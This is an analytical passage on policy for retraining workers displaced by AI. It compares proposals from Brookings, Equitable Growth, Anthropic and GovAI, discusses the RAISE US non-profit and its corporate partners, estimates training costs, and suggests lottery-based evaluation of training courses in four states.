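Brookings' *Workforce policy for the age of AI* argues that AI's effects will be uneven and that policy should be targeted and adaptive. One way to target help is to select people rather than courses, starting with the 6.1 million workers whom Brookings identified as highly exposed to AI and badly placed to adapt. At $13,000 each, training them all would cost about $79 billion, or some 20 times this year's combined funding for the WIOA programmes described earlier. Most of them won't need training soon, if ever, so it would be more sensible to keep money available for those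 who lose their jobs.

Equitable Growth, a Washington think tank, puts more weight on the size and speed of help. Its study of TAA recommends limiting displacement, matching help to the scale of the disruption, delivering it quickly and letting workers choose their own direction. TAA shows that a narrowly targeted programme can have well-designed benefits and still miss most of the people who need them. Equitable Growth's *Five policy planks to prepare U.S. workers for dislocation* adds that uncertainty about AI does not justify waiting.

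Equitable Growth and Jacobs, writing for Brookings, also differ on how much to rely on retraining. Equitable Growth wants high-quality training for in-demand jobs. Jacobs doubts that organisers can tell which jobs those will be and advises treating retraining as only one part of the response. Brookings' *Getting to all-of-the-above* (2026) sets out a four-part framework of "brakes, steers, buffers, and shifts". Anthropic goes further, arguing that if AI can replace human labour across most of the economy, even the best realistic mix of retraining and job matching may not be enough, and governments would have to consider how fast companies roll AI out.

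RAISE US is testing ideas with states and large employers instead of waiting for the federal government. According to *AI is plowing through the workplace* (Boak, 2026), Gina Raimondo, a former Democratic commerce secretary, and Eric Holcomb, a former Republican governor of Indiana, launched the non-profit in June 2026 with more than $500 million. It is starting in Arkansas, Connecticut, Maryland and Utah, where it wants to connect schools more closely with employers. It is also considering changes to corporate taxes and other incentives to keep people in work. It won further corporate funding in October, according to *RAISE US, new group to help steer AI-era workforce* (Allen, 2026).

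Employers know more than most governments about the jobs they expect to fill, which is a good reason to involve them in retraining. But the partners of RAISE US include Amazon, Microsoft, Anthropic and the OpenAI Foundation, some of which profit when other firms automate. They may prefer training to policies that would slow automation or make it more expensive. The $500 million is also small next to the problem, since it would pay for about 38,000 training places at $13,000 each.

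Retraining policy could still fund good experiments. GovAI's *Addressing the U.S. Labor Market Impacts of Advanced AI* calls for better tracking of moves between jobs, and Heck wants public money to support rigorous evaluation. The four states could assign places in oversubscribed courses by lottery, include both exposed and less exposed occupations, and use wage records to follow all applicants for at least five years. Those records usually lack occupation codes, so the states would also have to ask people what work they do and, if they have lost a job, who or what does it now.
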